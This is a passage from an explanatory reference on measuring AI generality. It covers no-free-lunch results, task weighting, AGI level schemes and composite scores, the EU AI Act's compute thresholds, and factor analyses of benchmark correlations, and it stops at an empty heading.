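If the set of possible problems is finite, they can all have equal weight, and the no-free-lunch theorems describe what happens then. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, gives the exact statement for search, which he helped to prove in the 1990s. Let *f* be a function that gives every point in a finite set X a value from a finite set Y. An algorithm A examines *m* different points, and Φ measures how good the values it finds are. Then

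Σ 𝔼(Φ | *f*, *m*, A), summed over all functions *f* from X to Y,

is the same for every algorithm A, where 𝔼 means the expected value. An algorithm that beats random search on some functions must lose to it by as much, in total, on the others.

In the version for learning, suppose a test has three yes-or-no questions and a learner sees the answers to the first two. Two of the eight possible answer keys fit those answers, one with "yes" for the third question and one with "no", so any guess is right for one key and wrong for the other. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) give the general result in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*. Over all problems with two possible labels, every learner averages 50% on examples it has not seen.

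Therefore, no learner is better than the rest when all possible problems count equally. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, use this result to argue against definitions of AGI that cover every computable task. They add that a system with finite energy to spread over infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. This argument is separate from the theorem, which holds even for a learner with unlimited energy. The energy argument assumes that each task needs its own share, which is wrong to the extent that the system can reuse what it has already learned.

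#### The problems the world presents

Equal weighting poorly describes the problems people have, because under it almost every data set is noise. A bound that Goldblum and colleagues cite implies that fewer than one string of bits in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more, whereas real data sets compress a great deal. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) calls equal weighting an "additional and unmotivated assumption". *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that some learners beat others once simpler problems carry more weight. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem does not apply to universal intelligence because their weights are unequal.

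Wolpert agrees that the theorem is not a reason to use equal weights, but warns that unequal weights alone don't favour any particular algorithm. The algorithm must also fit the problems it will meet. In his formula, the probability that A gets a given result is the sum, over all *f*, of the probability of meeting *f* times the probability that A gets that result on *f*. Goldblum and colleagues provide some evidence that neural networks fit the problems people care about. Networks designed for images also learned from tables of airline delays and advertising clicks, rearranged as pictures, although the structure of this data is nothing like that of a photograph.

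Even ordinary scientific practice relies on this kind of fit. Researchers usually choose the learning method that does best on examples held back from training. Averaged over all possible problems, choosing the method that did worst on those examples would work equally well. Nobody does this, so Wolpert infers that scientists share an assumption about which problems occur in the world, although that assumption is very hard to write down.

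In 2025 Yann LeCun, one of Goldfeder's co-authors, argued publicly about the same issue with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from, but said that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems and feel general because they cannot see what they are missing. This is true, but most possible problems are noise. Their chess example is better because it shows that people are weak even at some tasks they care about. Magnus Carlsen is the best human player and still loses to ordinary chess programs.

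### Benchmarks that claim to be general

A practical benchmark needs a finite list of tasks. Raji and colleagues examine how the tasks in two influential benchmarks were chosen, and whether the results measure what people think they measure, a property called construct validity.

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) began with 30 proposed tasks from an informal survey of its developers' colleagues. The developers dropped many for practical reasons, such as licensing problems, awkward formats or too little room for models to improve, and kept eight or nine. In all of these, a system had to classify a sentence or a pair of sentences. Raji and colleagues note that the tasks did not test how context changes what a speaker means. Even so, when a Microsoft model passed the human score on GLUE's successor in 2021, the company called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

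ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, was an attempt to map the whole world of objects. Its categories came from WordNet, a database of English words that other researchers had built for a different purpose. About 45% of the pictures came from the United States, and only about 1% each from China and India. Searching in Hindi instead of English would have produced very different pictures of a wedding or a spice.

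Raji and colleagues do not think adding more tasks would solve the problem. They want benchmarks to test specific tasks in a stated context. For broader questions, they recommend other methods, such as test items designed to cover a skill systematically, audits, close study of errors, and removing parts of a system to see what each contributes.

Their evidence is strong against GLUE and ImageNet as measures of general ability, since neither benchmark's tasks were chosen based on an account of what that ability includes. It is weaker against tests that sample a known set of tasks. Nobody has a complete list of tasks, but some markets come close to providing one, and a score on the Remote Labor Index can at least represent performance on part of the freelance market.

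### Ways of setting the weights

There are four common ways of deciding how much each task should count.

| Basis for weights | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Simplicity | Most of what makes a task useful to people |
| Human abilities | Useful tasks that people cannot do |
| Economic value | Unpaid work, and work that has become cheap |
| Frequency of use | Rare emergencies, and tasks nobody yet gives to AI |

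Human abilities are familiar, and AI systems can be compared with people on them. But Goldfeder and colleagues point out that some animals navigate by echo far better than any person, and a measure based on human abilities gives such tasks no weight, however useful they are. They add that definitions limited to "cognitive" tasks also leave out physical ones, such as walking.

Weighting tasks by economic value seems more objective because markets put prices on work. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe a leaked document in which OpenAI and Microsoft treated a system as AGI if it generated hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue. They object that by this standard, Google's advertising software and Aladdin, BlackRock's system for managing investments, would probably be more general than any language model. This is a good objection to using total revenue, but a weaker one to using value as a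 weight, because a weighted score would give Aladdin credit only for the small share of valuable work it can do. Prices still miss a great deal, such as caring for one's own children. They also fall when a task becomes easy to automate, so translation could lose most of its weight while remaining just as useful.

Choosing tasks by how often people request them comes closest to matching what a system will actually be used for. But an assistant that handles 9,990 routine requests correctly and fails in all 10 emergencies still scores 99.9%. Records of use also reflect what people already expect AI to do. Hardly anyone asks a chatbot to load a dishwasher, so being unable to do it barely lowers a chatbot's score.

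A buyer can weight each kind of task by its share of their own work. For an office whose work is 70% writing, 20% coding and 10% physical control, System X scores 0.83 and System Y 0.60. For a warehouse with 10% writing, 10% coding and 80% physical control, X scores 0.34 and Y still scores 0.60. The office should buy X and the warehouse Y, but neither result settles which system is more general. A developer who claims generality for everyone can't rely on one buyer's weights. The claim is most convincing if the system stays ahead under every weighting a reasonable critic might propose, and critics can check this only if the developer publishes a separate score for each kind of task.

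## Adding up abilities into levels and scores

Separate scores for each kind of task are informative, but long lists of scores are hard to compare. Researchers have therefore tried to combine the scores into a level, a grade or a percentage. To do this, they have to decide which people to compare the machine with, and whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another.

### Levels of AGI

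*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates AI systems on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks it can do, though the paper's table has only two columns for it, narrow and general.

| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
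|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, IBM's Watson | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

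Above the first level, the percentiles rank a system against adults who have the relevant skill. A system's written English, for example, is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. Morris and colleagues require a general system to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Physical skills make a system more general but aren't required.

A system's overall level is the one it reaches on most tasks. Morris and colleagues judged the chatbots of September 2023 to be Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, so they rated them Emerging AGI overall.

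A system's level depends on how many tasks count as "most". Suppose a test has ten tasks, and a system's percentiles among skilled adults are 99, 99, 95, 95, 92, 91, 60, 55, 20 and 10. If "most" means more than half, the system is an Expert AGI, because it reaches the 90th percentile on six tasks. If "most" means 80%, it is Competent, and if it means 90%, it is Emerging. Morris and colleagues don't choose a figure, but they expect it to be very high and below 100%, since no person performs consistently well at everything either. They also leave the list of tasks open and want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks.

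AGI Society points out that Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman gave neither a definition nor a test when they spoke in September 2026 of AGI's arrival. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by this standard because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, though his verdict also depends on what "most" means.

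### Five grades of generality

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, call the levels a valuable starting point, but argue that generality comes in degrees and is not a yes-or-no property. Policymakers who want to forecast an agent's impact need to know how general it is. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five grades, plus a zero for systems that can't do anything:

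- **G.1:** masters one task, such as a single game, and cannot transfer the skill even to closely related ones
- **G.2:** masters a family of similar tasks, such as board games
- **G.3:** works across domains that need different abilities, such as language and logic
- **G.4:** works across the majority of human cognitive domains
- **G.5:** does the entire range of human cognitive tasks

They place AlphaGo at G.1 and ChatGPT-3.5 at G.3. Unlike the two-column table, the grades distinguish a program that plays one board game from one that plays several. But the boundary between G.3 and G.4 again depends on a list of domains that nobody has agreed on. The grades mostly measure breadth. The cabinet of a hundred board-game programs would qualify for G.2, although none of its programs can use anything another has learned.

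### Ten abilities and a percentage

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of ...". Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many different mental tests and studying which scores rise and fall together. The theory arranges abilities in three layers, with a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

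The score uses ten broad abilities, each worth 10%. Hendrycks and colleagues divide each ability into narrower ones and split the 10% among them. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, consists of deduction (2%), induction (4%), working out what other people know or believe (2%), planning (1%) and adaptation (1%). In one adaptation test, the system sorts cards by a hidden rule that it must infer from being told "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 got full marks on these five abilities except for induction, where it got half marks, and adaptation, where it got none, for a total of 7% out of 10%.

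| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

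The zeros for memory storage reflect a real weakness of these models. Neither could remember new information days later unless someone supplied it again. Users work around this by putting whole documents into each request, and they reduce factual errors by letting the model search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they can make a system look more general than it is.

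Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a model by hand using the best tests available. This makes it harder for developers to train on the exact questions, but two graders may reach different totals. The definition's website still lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so there are no official scores for the models of 2026.

Basing the list on an established theory prevents researchers from inventing abilities that suit their favourite model. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that they still have to choose how to adapt human tests, weight the abilities and combine the results. The theory also doesn't fully determine the list. One well-known version has 16 broad abilities, and according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical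 or sensory ones. That version also treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, while Hendrycks and colleagues score them separately. If those two scores were averaged into one, leaving nine equally weighted abilities, GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to 61%.

Including physical skills can make a much bigger difference. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws on CHC, but gives half the weight to sensorimotor ability and the other half to the average of its cognitive domains. Suppose a system scores 0.9 in each of four cognitive domains and 0.1 in sensorimotor ability. Its generality would be 0.5 under this rule, 0.74 with five equal weights, and 0.9 without the physical domain.

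### What an average hides

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score could be misleading. A system could score 90% even if it couldn't store any new memories, so they recommend also publishing the ten separate scores.

A composite score can mislead even when none of its component scores is zero. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra scored 170 in mathematics, but it trailed Fable by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A company that used the overall index to choose between them for programming would have picked the model with the lower software engineering score.

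An ordinary average lets strengths cancel out weaknesses. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that a measure of generality should limit this, because an essential ability that is missing can hold back all the others. The proposed measure uses the generalised mean. For *n* abilities with scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, this is

M_p = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

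The number *p* sets how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. When *p* is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls without limit, it approaches the lowest score. Fourati's overall score is the average of M_p over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

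| Rule | Nine abilities at 0.9, one at 0.1 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.82 | 27% | 58% |
| Geometric mean | 0.72 | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean | 0.50 | 0% | 0% |
| Lowest score | 0.10 | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's score | 0.70 | 7% | 24% |

(Fourati starts from 58% for GPT-5, one point above the total that Hendrycks and colleagues now give.)

GPT-5's geometric mean should be zero, since one of its ten scores, memory storage, is zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces every zero with one-millionth. Using one-thousandth instead would raise the geometric mean from 16% to about 31%. If GPT-5 scored 30% on memory storage, its arithmetic mean would rise by only 3 points, but its geometric mean would rise to roughly 55%. A developer who wanted to raise the geometric mean would therefore work on memory first.

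As evidence for the stricter score of 24% for GPT-5, Fourati points out that it is closer than 58% to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar visual puzzles, where two versions scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak support because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average of ten abilities are on different scales, so there is no reason they should match.

Strict averages also treat a low score as a sign that an essential ability is missing, when the test may only be very hard. Fourati also applies the method to 17 public benchmarks, on which GPT-5.1 has an arithmetic mean of 58% and a harmonic mean of about 11%. One of the 17 is a set of very hard math contest problems, on which the model scored 1%. That benchmark lowers the harmonic mean far more than any gap in everyday skills does, and without it the harmonic mean would be about 28%.

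People don't always meet the strict standard either. A blind person would score close to zero on visual processing, and so on any rule that takes the lowest score, but this wouldn't mean they lack general intelligence. Whether a weakness limits everything else depends on the work and on the help available. The lowest score is the best guide when a job needs all ten abilities at once, but the arithmetic mean is closer to the system's value for a user who can keep it away from tasks it does badly.

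### Google DeepMind's profiles

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) sets out a Google DeepMind framework that does not average across abilities, so it needs no averaging rule. The framework has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, require several faculties to work together.

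Evaluators test a system on many tasks for each faculty, preferably private ones that it can't have seen in training. They then give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions and tools. Finally, they work out what share of the people the system outperforms on each faculty and plot the ten results as a profile. They still have to average the task scores within each faculty.

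The comparison group is a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. Morris and colleagues would compare a system only with people who have the relevant skill, which can give a very different result. Suppose 5% of adults can program, and a system programs better than half of them. It is at the 50th percentile of programmers but the 97.5th percentile of all adults, because it also beats the 95% who can't program.

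Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real-world settings. Most people would not meet that standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all ten. The true share is larger because people who are strong in one faculty tend to be strong in others.

Burnell and colleagues test a system with its built-in tools, since users get both the model and the tools. They accept that this makes some results harder to interpret. If a system can search the web during a history test, the test no longer measures its memory. Hendrycks and colleagues would say the search tool hides a weakness, so the two approaches could give the same product very different memory scores.

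The framework doesn't yet include results for any real system, and its sample profiles are invented. Burnell and colleagues found too few good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the AGI debate, reports that DeepMind has offered $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five faculties it considers least well covered.

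### Whether human abilities suit machines

All these measures compare machines with people, and most take their categories from human psychology. Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that a machine with a given score on a human test can't necessarily do what a person with that score can do. Someone who passes a bar exam can usually follow a client's story and notice inconsistencies in it. The exam doesn't test these skills directly, because people who can pass it tend to have them, but a machine may pass without them.

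The categories may also fit machines badly. Psychologists found the CHC abilities by studying how people differ from one another, so an ability that every healthy adult has to the same degree would not show up as a category, even though a machine could lack it entirely. Machines also have abilities that people don't. Burnell and colleagues mention sensing distance with lasers, generating images directly and taking in text without seeing or hearing it. Their framework includes text perception, but they are unsure how much it should count towards AGI.

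Human standards also cap the score. GPT-5 already had the full 10% for mathematics in 2025. Later models have solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, but they could not score any higher. The total can therefore measure how much of the human range a system covers, but not how far the system exceeds it.

These are good reasons not to treat the ten abilities as a description of how a machine works, but they matter less if the question is only whether a machine can do what people can do. A list of human abilities suits that question, and it has already been useful, because the zero for memory storage revealed a weakness that high marks on knowledge and mathematics would have hidden. Evidence that the scores predict practical performance is still missing. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have yet to show how a weakness in each faculty affects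 real work. Hong reports that the two models at the top of Epoch's index were among those that fell short on its tests of everyday work, which is a reason for caution.

### How EU law draws the line

A regulator has to turn a profile of abilities into a yes or no, because a company needs to know whether the rules apply to it. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives developers of "general-purpose AI models" duties such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. It defines these as models that show "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act doesn't specify how many tasks make a wide range, but its preamble suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should qualify.

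The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 turn this into a practical two-part test. A model is presumed to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language (as text or audio) or turn text into images or video. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of data, so a model with a billion parameters would cross the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. A model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations is also presumed to pose systemic risk, which brings further duties.

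Neither part of the test measures what a model can do. Developers can estimate the amount of computation before they finish training, but it is only a rough guide to breadth. As training methods improve, developers can build equally broad models with less computation and stay below the threshold. The list of outputs describes the form of what a model produces, not the range of tasks it can do.

The Commission therefore allows exceptions in both directions. One of its examples is a model that took 10²⁴ operations to train and only transcribes speech. It passes both parts of the test, since it produces text, but it isn't general-purpose because it can do only a narrow set of tasks. A model that controls many kinds of robot without producing language, images or video would fail the test, however many jobs it could do. It could still count as general-purpose if regulators judged that it displayed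 significant generality, which would require them to look at its tasks.

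## Whether skills rise and fall together

Levels, percentages and profiles all measure how much a system can do, while the general factor from psychology describes the tendency of skills to rise and fall together. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that the debate over AGI has mostly ignored this older meaning of general intelligence.

Suppose four AI systems score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on a writing test, and each gets the same score on a coding test. Another four get the same writing scores, but their coding scores are 80, 60, 40 and 20 respectively. Both groups have the same average on each test, but they differ in the correlation between writing and coding scores, which can range from −1 to 1. It is 1 in the first group, where the best writer is also the best coder, and −1 in the second, where the best writer is the worst coder.

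### Spearman's general factor

In 1904, the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported a comparison of schoolchildren's standing in subjects such as classics, French and mathematics with their performance on simple sensory tests, such as telling musical notes apart. The measures tended to correlate positively. Psychologists call a set of correlations that are all positive a positive manifold. Spearman explained the pattern by proposing that every test draws partly on one general ability, which he called *g*, and partly on something specific to that test.

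According to Krakauer, later researchers found the same pattern across many sets of tests, populations and cultures. The general factors from sets of tests that different psychologists built to measure different abilities correlate at more than 0.95. A person's *g* also helps predict their education, job performance and health. The correlations are well established, but psychologists still disagree about what causes them. Spearman thought of *g* as a kind of mental energy, and others have proposed processing speed or a particular network of brain regions.

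### From a table of scores to one factor

To look for a general factor in AI, researchers start with a table that has one row per model and one column per test. They standardise each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that every test has a variance of 1. They then calculate the correlation between every pair of columns, which gives 28 correlations for eight tests.

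Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the standardised scores that varies most from model to model, using weights whose squares add up to 1. This sum is the first principal component. Its variance, λ₁, is the largest eigenvalue of the table of correlations. Since *K* standardised tests have a total variance of *K*, the first component accounts for a share λ₁/*K* of the variation. If every pair of tests has the same positive correlation *r*, the share is

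λ₁/*K* = (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*

Krakauer found that all 28 correlations among eight AI benchmarks were positive, ranging from 0.42 to 0.96 with an average of 0.82. If each were exactly 0.82, the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix would be 1 + 7 × 0.82 = 6.74, and the first principal component would account for 6.74/8, or 84%, of the variation. The other seven components would account for about 2% each, so a single number per model would be enough to reconstruct most of the table of scores.

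The first component's share of the variation also depends on the number of tests. Even if the tests are unrelated, it is at least 12.5% with eight tests and 25% with four, and chance correlations push it higher in a small sample. Researchers therefore use a check called parallel analysis. They shuffle each column of the table thousands of times, which breaks any real link between the tests, and keep a component only if it is larger than the matching component in 95% of the shuffled tables.

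Factor analysis, a closely related method, splits each score into a part that comes from common factors and a part specific to the test, such as a model's trouble with an unusual answer format (Kearns, 2025, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*). Principal component analysis doesn't separate the two parts, so it usually gives a somewhat larger share of the variation. In the example of eight tests, a single common factor would account for 82% of the variation instead of 84%.

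### What researchers have found in AI models

Ryan Burnell and three co-authors made the first attempt in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), using 29 language models. As Kearns reports, the average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and they settled on three factors, called language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. Their statistical model fitted the data poorly, as they had expected with so few language models.

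Ilić and Gignac (2024) used a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard, removed those they judged redundant, and analyzed the remaining 591 models' scores on 12 benchmarks. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.73, and one factor accounted for about 66% of the variation. They had hoped to find separate factors for abilities taken from human psychology, such as reasoning and domain knowledge, but could not make such a model fit. They concluded that the scores were better described as achievement than as intelligence, because the benchmarks mostly rewarded acquired knowledge.

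More recent models show a similar pattern. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks, covering science questions, contest mathematics, programming, long documents and tool use. Parallel analysis supported one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation. Each benchmark's correlation with this factor (its loading) was between 0.77 and 0.94.

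In people, the first component typically accounts for only 40–60% of the variance. This doesn't mean that a model's skills are more closely correlated than a person's, because collections of AI models mix weak and strong systems. A sample of toddlers and adults would also have a very large general factor, since the adults would do better on every test.

The choice of tests matters too. The ten benchmarks work mostly through text and code, so they resemble one another more than the tests in a human battery do. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models a version of Raven's matrices, a classic intelligence test where the task is to work out the missing shape in a three-by-three grid. When the puzzles were images, the models' accuracy had almost no correlation (0.09) with their average on standard benchmarks. GPT-5 solved 28% and the open model Qwen3-VL solved 49%, while people average 81%.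 On a version made of letters and symbols, GPT-5 scored 54% and nine people averaged 43%.

Ten models are too few to establish that the true correlation is near zero. It could easily be moderately positive or negative. But the result is a good reason not to assume that a factor found in text benchmarks extends to visual tasks.

### Has the factor weakened?

Krakauer suggests that the general factor in AI peaked in 2023–24 and has since declined. The data cover 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 and 14 benchmarks, but only 42% of the model-benchmark pairs have scores. Krakauer tracked the factor over time using four benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, contest mathematics and programming.

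| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

In Krakauer's account, the share was highest when every developer was training bigger models on more data, which raised all the scores together. Developers then began to specialise. The last period includes the first reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. The extra work helps more with contest mathematics than with recalling facts.

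This is plausible, but the samples are too small to establish it. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models from mid-2024, the first component reached 64% in one shuffle out of twenty. With only four models it would reach 64% by chance more often, so the last figure in the table is very weak evidence of a pattern. The fall from 92% to 80% comes from comparing eight models with seven. When Krakauer instead added models to the sample one by one, the first component's share never fell below 90%.

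Correlations can also fall because the tests have become too easy. Once most new models score above 90% on school arithmetic, the remaining differences between them are largely noise, which lowers correlations even if the models' abilities are as closely linked as before. Changing the tests can also have a large effect. For the nine models with results on six benchmarks, the first component accounted for only about 62% of the variance in scores, and the correlation between programming and a harder test of general knowledge was just 0.04.

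Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs, such as knowledge gained at the expense of programming. After subtracting the first component from five benchmarks, Krakauer found that the ten remaining correlations averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. But the subtraction itself produces this result. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights, so each model's remaining scores must add up to nearly zero, which forces the average correlation to about −0.25. The two pairs that stayed clearly positive are more informative: contest mathematics with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53). These may be real clusters of skills, though the evidence comes from only 19 models.

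Comparing each model's results across categories also shows whether skills move together. In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) tested 22 models, many at several settings for thinking time, on 820 problems in seven categories. They measured ability in logits, where each logit multiplies the odds of success on a typical problem by about 2.7. The models spanned roughly three logits overall, but a model's ability in any one category was usually within a few tenths of a logit of its overall ability. If a model scores 50% on a problem, a gain of 0.3 logits would raise its expected score to 57%, and a gain of three logits would raise it to 95%.

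The profiles are flat partly because Patel and colleagues designed each problem to combine several skills. In one problem, a historian has a letter dated 1955 and asks which building hosted the meeting it describes. The letterhead includes a ZIP code, and ZIP codes did not exist until 1963, so the right response is that the meeting probably never happened. Solving this takes historical knowledge, careful reading and a willingness to question the request. When every category contains such problems, a weakness in one skill lowers the scores in all categories. The result shows that models differ mainly in their overall level on mixed tasks, which many real jobs resemble, but it is weak evidence that the separate skills rise together.

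### What can produce a general factor

The simplest explanation for why benchmark scores rise together is that newer models are better at nearly everything. Krakauer tested this by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing how far each model was above or below the line. For 19 models on five benchmarks, this adjustment lowered the average correlation from 0.82 to 0.71 and the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. Release dates therefore explain part of the common factor, but most of it remains among models of the same age.

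The remaining correlation could have several causes, which correlations alone can't separate. It could come from shared machinery, since nearly all these models use the same kind of network, the transformer, and learn by predicting the next word. It could equally come from shared training data, since developers draw on much of the same web text, and a model that has learned more of it will know more about both law and chemistry. Benchmark preparation could also contribute, since developers know which benchmarks people will look at, and a company with the money to prepare a model for one can prepare it for the rest.

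The factor need not reflect a single ability. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that each test draws on a large sample of small, independent elements of the mind, and that tests correlate because their samples overlap. Suppose there are 1,000 unrelated elements and each test uses 600 at random. Any two tests will share about 360 elements, so their correlation will be about 360/600, or 0.6. With eight such tests, the first component accounts for 65% of the variation, almost the same as the share Ilić and Gignac found. Something similar must happen to some extent in AI benchmarks, because a written question on any subject requires a model to understand the wording, follow instructions and give the answer in the right format.

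In 2006, van der Maas and colleagues proposed another account, mutualism, in which skills start out independent and help one another grow. In a simplified version, each of two skills ends up equal to its starting talent plus half the final level of the other skill. Someone with a talent of 4 for reading and 4 for arithmetic reaches 8 in both. If their talent for reading were 10 instead, they would reach 16 in reading, and their arithmetic would also rise, to 12. Across a population whose two talents are unrelated and equally variable, the final skills would correlate at 0.8.

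In AI, mutualism would amount to positive transfer between tasks. If transfer were common, we would expect a general factor, but finding one doesn't prove that any transfer took place. A hundred collectors might each own a cabinet of separate board-game programs, like the one at the start of this reference, with wealthier collectors buying better programs for every game. Scores at chess, draughts and backgammon would then correlate strongly across the cabinets, and a factor analysis would find a dominant general factor. That factor would reflect the collectors' wealth, and there would still be no transfer between the programs in any cabinet.

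A larger training budget can improve many separate skills at once, so their scores may rise together even if the skills have little else in common. A strong general factor therefore can't show whether one broad system has something that many narrow ones lack. Answering that requires measuring transfer directly, by testing whether training on one skill improves another.

### Is the factor just a measure of size?

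Kearns uses factor models to examine the construct validity of benchmark scores. Tests of the same ability should correlate with one another (convergent validity), and more strongly than they correlate with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If a mathematics benchmark correlates as strongly with geography trivia as with another mathematics benchmark, its scores are not evidence of a distinct mathematical ability. Discriminant validity is hard to show when a general factor dominates.

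Kearns analysed 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles that includes detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. A standard factor analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. A curve fitted to parameter counts predicted 47% of the differences between models on this factor. Kearns concludes that the factor is largely a stand-in for size, and that the same is probably true of Ilić and Gignac's general factor. Methods made for people don't account for the effect of size, because people have no equivalent design setting that improves their results on most tests.

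In Kearns's alternative, model size influences several abilities, and scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. This produces three large factors instead of one dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The first covers simple counting and parsing, the second reasoning and common sense, and the third keeping track of many steps. Each begins to rise at a larger model size than the one before.

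Size clearly matters, but Kearns's results don't show that it fully explains the dominant factor. When Kearns controlled for the number of parameters, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. The S-shaped curve also gave three main factors without any information about size, and their shares (41%, 37% and 14%) were almost the same as with the size correction. So the curve, rather than the correction for size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Kearns's method also allows the factors to correlate, so they could still have a common cause, much as a general factor sits above the broad abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. However, the number of parameters is only a rough measure of scale, and a measure that also included the amount and quality of training might explain more.

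A good account of models' abilities should also predict their results on new tasks. Kearns left out each of the 19 tasks in turn and predicted the best models' scores on it from their scores on the other tasks and the weaker models' scores. The average squared error was 1.16 with Kearns's model, which has five factors in all, and 1.47 with one based on five principal components. Kearns's model had the lower error on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both did much better than predictions based on size alone, which had an error of 3.56, so a model's results on other tasks contain useful information that its size does not.

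Kearns also points out that, in any study of this kind, it isn't clear what population the models represent. Companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and the mix of models changes within months. Many models are also closely related, so counting each one separately makes a sample look more informative than it is. The leaderboard Kearns used had 4,576 models but only 64 distinct architectures.

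### Why the factor can't measure one system's generality

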